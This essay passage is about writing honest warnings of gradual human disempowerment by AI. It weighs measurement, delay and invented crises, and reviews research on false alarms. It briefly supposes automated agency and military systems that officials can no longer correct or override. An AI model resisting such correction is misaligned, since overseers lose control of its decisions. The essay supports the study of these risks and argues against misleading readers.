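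An agency could plant errors in a sample of decisions each year and record how long its officials took to find and reverse them. If officials got faster as the agency automated more, perhaps because they had better tools, that would support waiting. If they got slower, or found the errors but couldn't make the system change its decisions, that would support Kulveit and colleagues. Researchers could also follow governments that promised to restore human control and count how many did so within their term. A strike by workers whose jobs had been partly automated would show how much influence they still had.

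The argument for waiting holds only if these measurements arrive in time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that humans might lose control of military systems through changes too subtle to detect before they have given up authority. It suggests that repeated measurements might reveal the loss earlier.

Waiting makes sense only for people who will find out quickly that they should stop. Suppose the chance that training works is 0.50 in the first year and then falls faster each year, to 0.49, 0.47, 0.43, 0.35 and 0.19. With *p* at 0.1, *A* at 1,000 and *K* at 3, the losses from each successive year of delay are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The agency should wait for two years and act in the third, when the chance is 0.47. If it acts only after seeing a fall large enough to justify action, it will act in the fourth year, at 0.43. If the figures also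 take two years to reach the minister, it will act in the sixth, at 0.19.

### Adding a crisis the writer doesn't expect

Some writers will conclude that the danger is urgent but that nobody will listen to a story about caseworkers retiring. They could add urgency honestly, for example by giving Ruth a name. They could also add a crisis that they privately believe has almost no chance of happening, such as the agency's system shutting down the country's banks in 2031.

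The best argument for inventing a crisis is that readers already underestimate how fast the chance of correcting the failure is falling, so the invented crisis brings their sense of urgency closer to the truth. If the writer is too scrupulous to invent one and readers ignore her, people may suffer. Fiction writers also invent disasters all the time without being called liars.

But readers of a scenario about AI risk, unlike readers of a novel, are usually trying to find out what might happen. They know that Ruth is invented, but they can't tell that the writer meant the retirements seriously and added the bank shutdown for effect. If they believe the story, they may be about as alarmed as they should be, but demand protection for the banks while the agency goes on losing its staff.

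The writer may also be wrong about the urgency. Readers who were right to wait would then act too early because of her, and they couldn't find the error in her real reasons because she has hidden them. Deceiving people for their own good is especially hard to defend in a story meant to warn that people are losing the ability to judge for themselves.

None of this rules out unlikely events. A writer who thinks a bank shutdown has a 2% chance can describe it in detail and state that estimate. Kasirzadeh's blackout isn't added drama in this sense either, because her hypothesis includes a triggering event. A fair test is whether a writer would print her estimate next to the scene. If the estimate would ruin the effect, the effect depends on readers believing something that she doesn't.

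She may not need the extra fear anyway. *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?*, which combines many experiments, found that making people feel more at risk generally had small effects by itself. The effects were largest when experimenters also convinced people that an action would work and that they could carry it out, with intentions changing by 0.98 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.45. A true paragraph about how to ask an agency for its test results might therefore influence readers more than a false one about the banks.

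### What false alarms do to later warnings

An invented crisis can also make readers ignore the next warning. In Carnation, Washington, a dam-failure siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake. One resident told Nautilus that she would now wait and try to find out whether the alarm was real, although she thought waiting was probably the wrong decision.

Experimental evidence suggests a smaller effect than her story does. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2024), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, had people in the UK play a game lasting ten seasons. Players started each season with 500 points, saw a forecast and said how much they would pay for protection against extreme weather. The forecast included a warning whenever it put the chance of an extreme season at 60% or more. For the first nine seasons, some players saw accurate probabilities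 and got false alarms in about 14% of seasons. Others saw forecasts that produced false alarms in about 47%.

Players who had experienced more false alarms offered less for protection when they got a warning. But the forecast probability affected their offers much more than past false alarms did, so they were still using the forecasts. A third group, whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons, offered more for protection afterwards, whether or not they got a warning.

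Studies outside the laboratory disagree with each other. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues list several in which people exposed to many false alarms were less likely to respond to tornado or other weather warnings. They also list studies of hurricanes and tornadoes that found no clear effect or mixed results. Such studies are difficult to interpret because places with many false alarms also differ from other places in many other ways. Bushfire CRC's *Crying Wolf* objects that people have come to take warning fatigue for granted. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *briefing note false alarms and near misses* (2023) accepts that people take fewer precautions over time against hazards with many false alarms, but says that agencies can reduce scepticism by being open.

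All of this research is about dangers that either arrive by a certain date or don't. A gradual failure story may never have a day on which everyone can see that it was wrong. One reader of *how much should the ideal person cry wolf*, an essay about warnings, cynically concluded that people who want to be believed should give no timetable. Another replied that readers would then treat the forecaster as useless from the start. An undated story avoids false alarms but gives readers no way to learn that its writer can be trusted.

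The essay defends honest false alarms. If losing the flock is a hundred times as bad as a needless warning, it is worth up to 99 false alarms to prevent one attack. A commenter pointed out that if the attack is only ten times as bad as a wasted trip for the neighbours who have to run up the hill, they will stop coming long before the shepherd should stop calling, and nobody will answer when the wolf arrives. Similarly, a reader with a job and children may stop responding to warnings long before a writer who worries about extinction sees reason to stop giving them.

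How much trust a writer should lose after a false alarm depends on how likely she said the disaster was. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* urges people not to dismiss someone because an unlikely disaster failed to happen. Suppose readers think it equally likely that a writer's probabilities are accurate and that the crisis she describes can't happen. If she gives the crisis a 5% chance this year and the year passes quietly, their confidence in her should fall only from 50% to 49%. After twenty quiet years with the same warning, it should be about 26%. If she had said 90%, a single quiet year should bring it down to 9%. A writer who presents an invented crisis as likely therefore risks far more of her credibility than one who gives an honest, low probability.

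Fear of raising a false alarm can also keep people silent. Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (*Crying wolf*, 2024) found in ten studies with 5,342 participants that people were reluctant to warn about unlikely but large risks. They expected others to call them alarmist and blame them for wasted resources if nothing happened. This silence would be especially harmful if Kulveit and colleagues are right, because people who learn of the problem late may have no good way to respond.

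A successful warning can look like a false alarm. If readers persuade the agency to train new caseworkers in 2030, its officials will still be able to decide claims in 2034, and a minister may then call the training a waste of money. The writer will have a better answer if she predicted in 2030 what the auditors' score would be without the training, and if a neighbouring agency that trained nobody has published its score.
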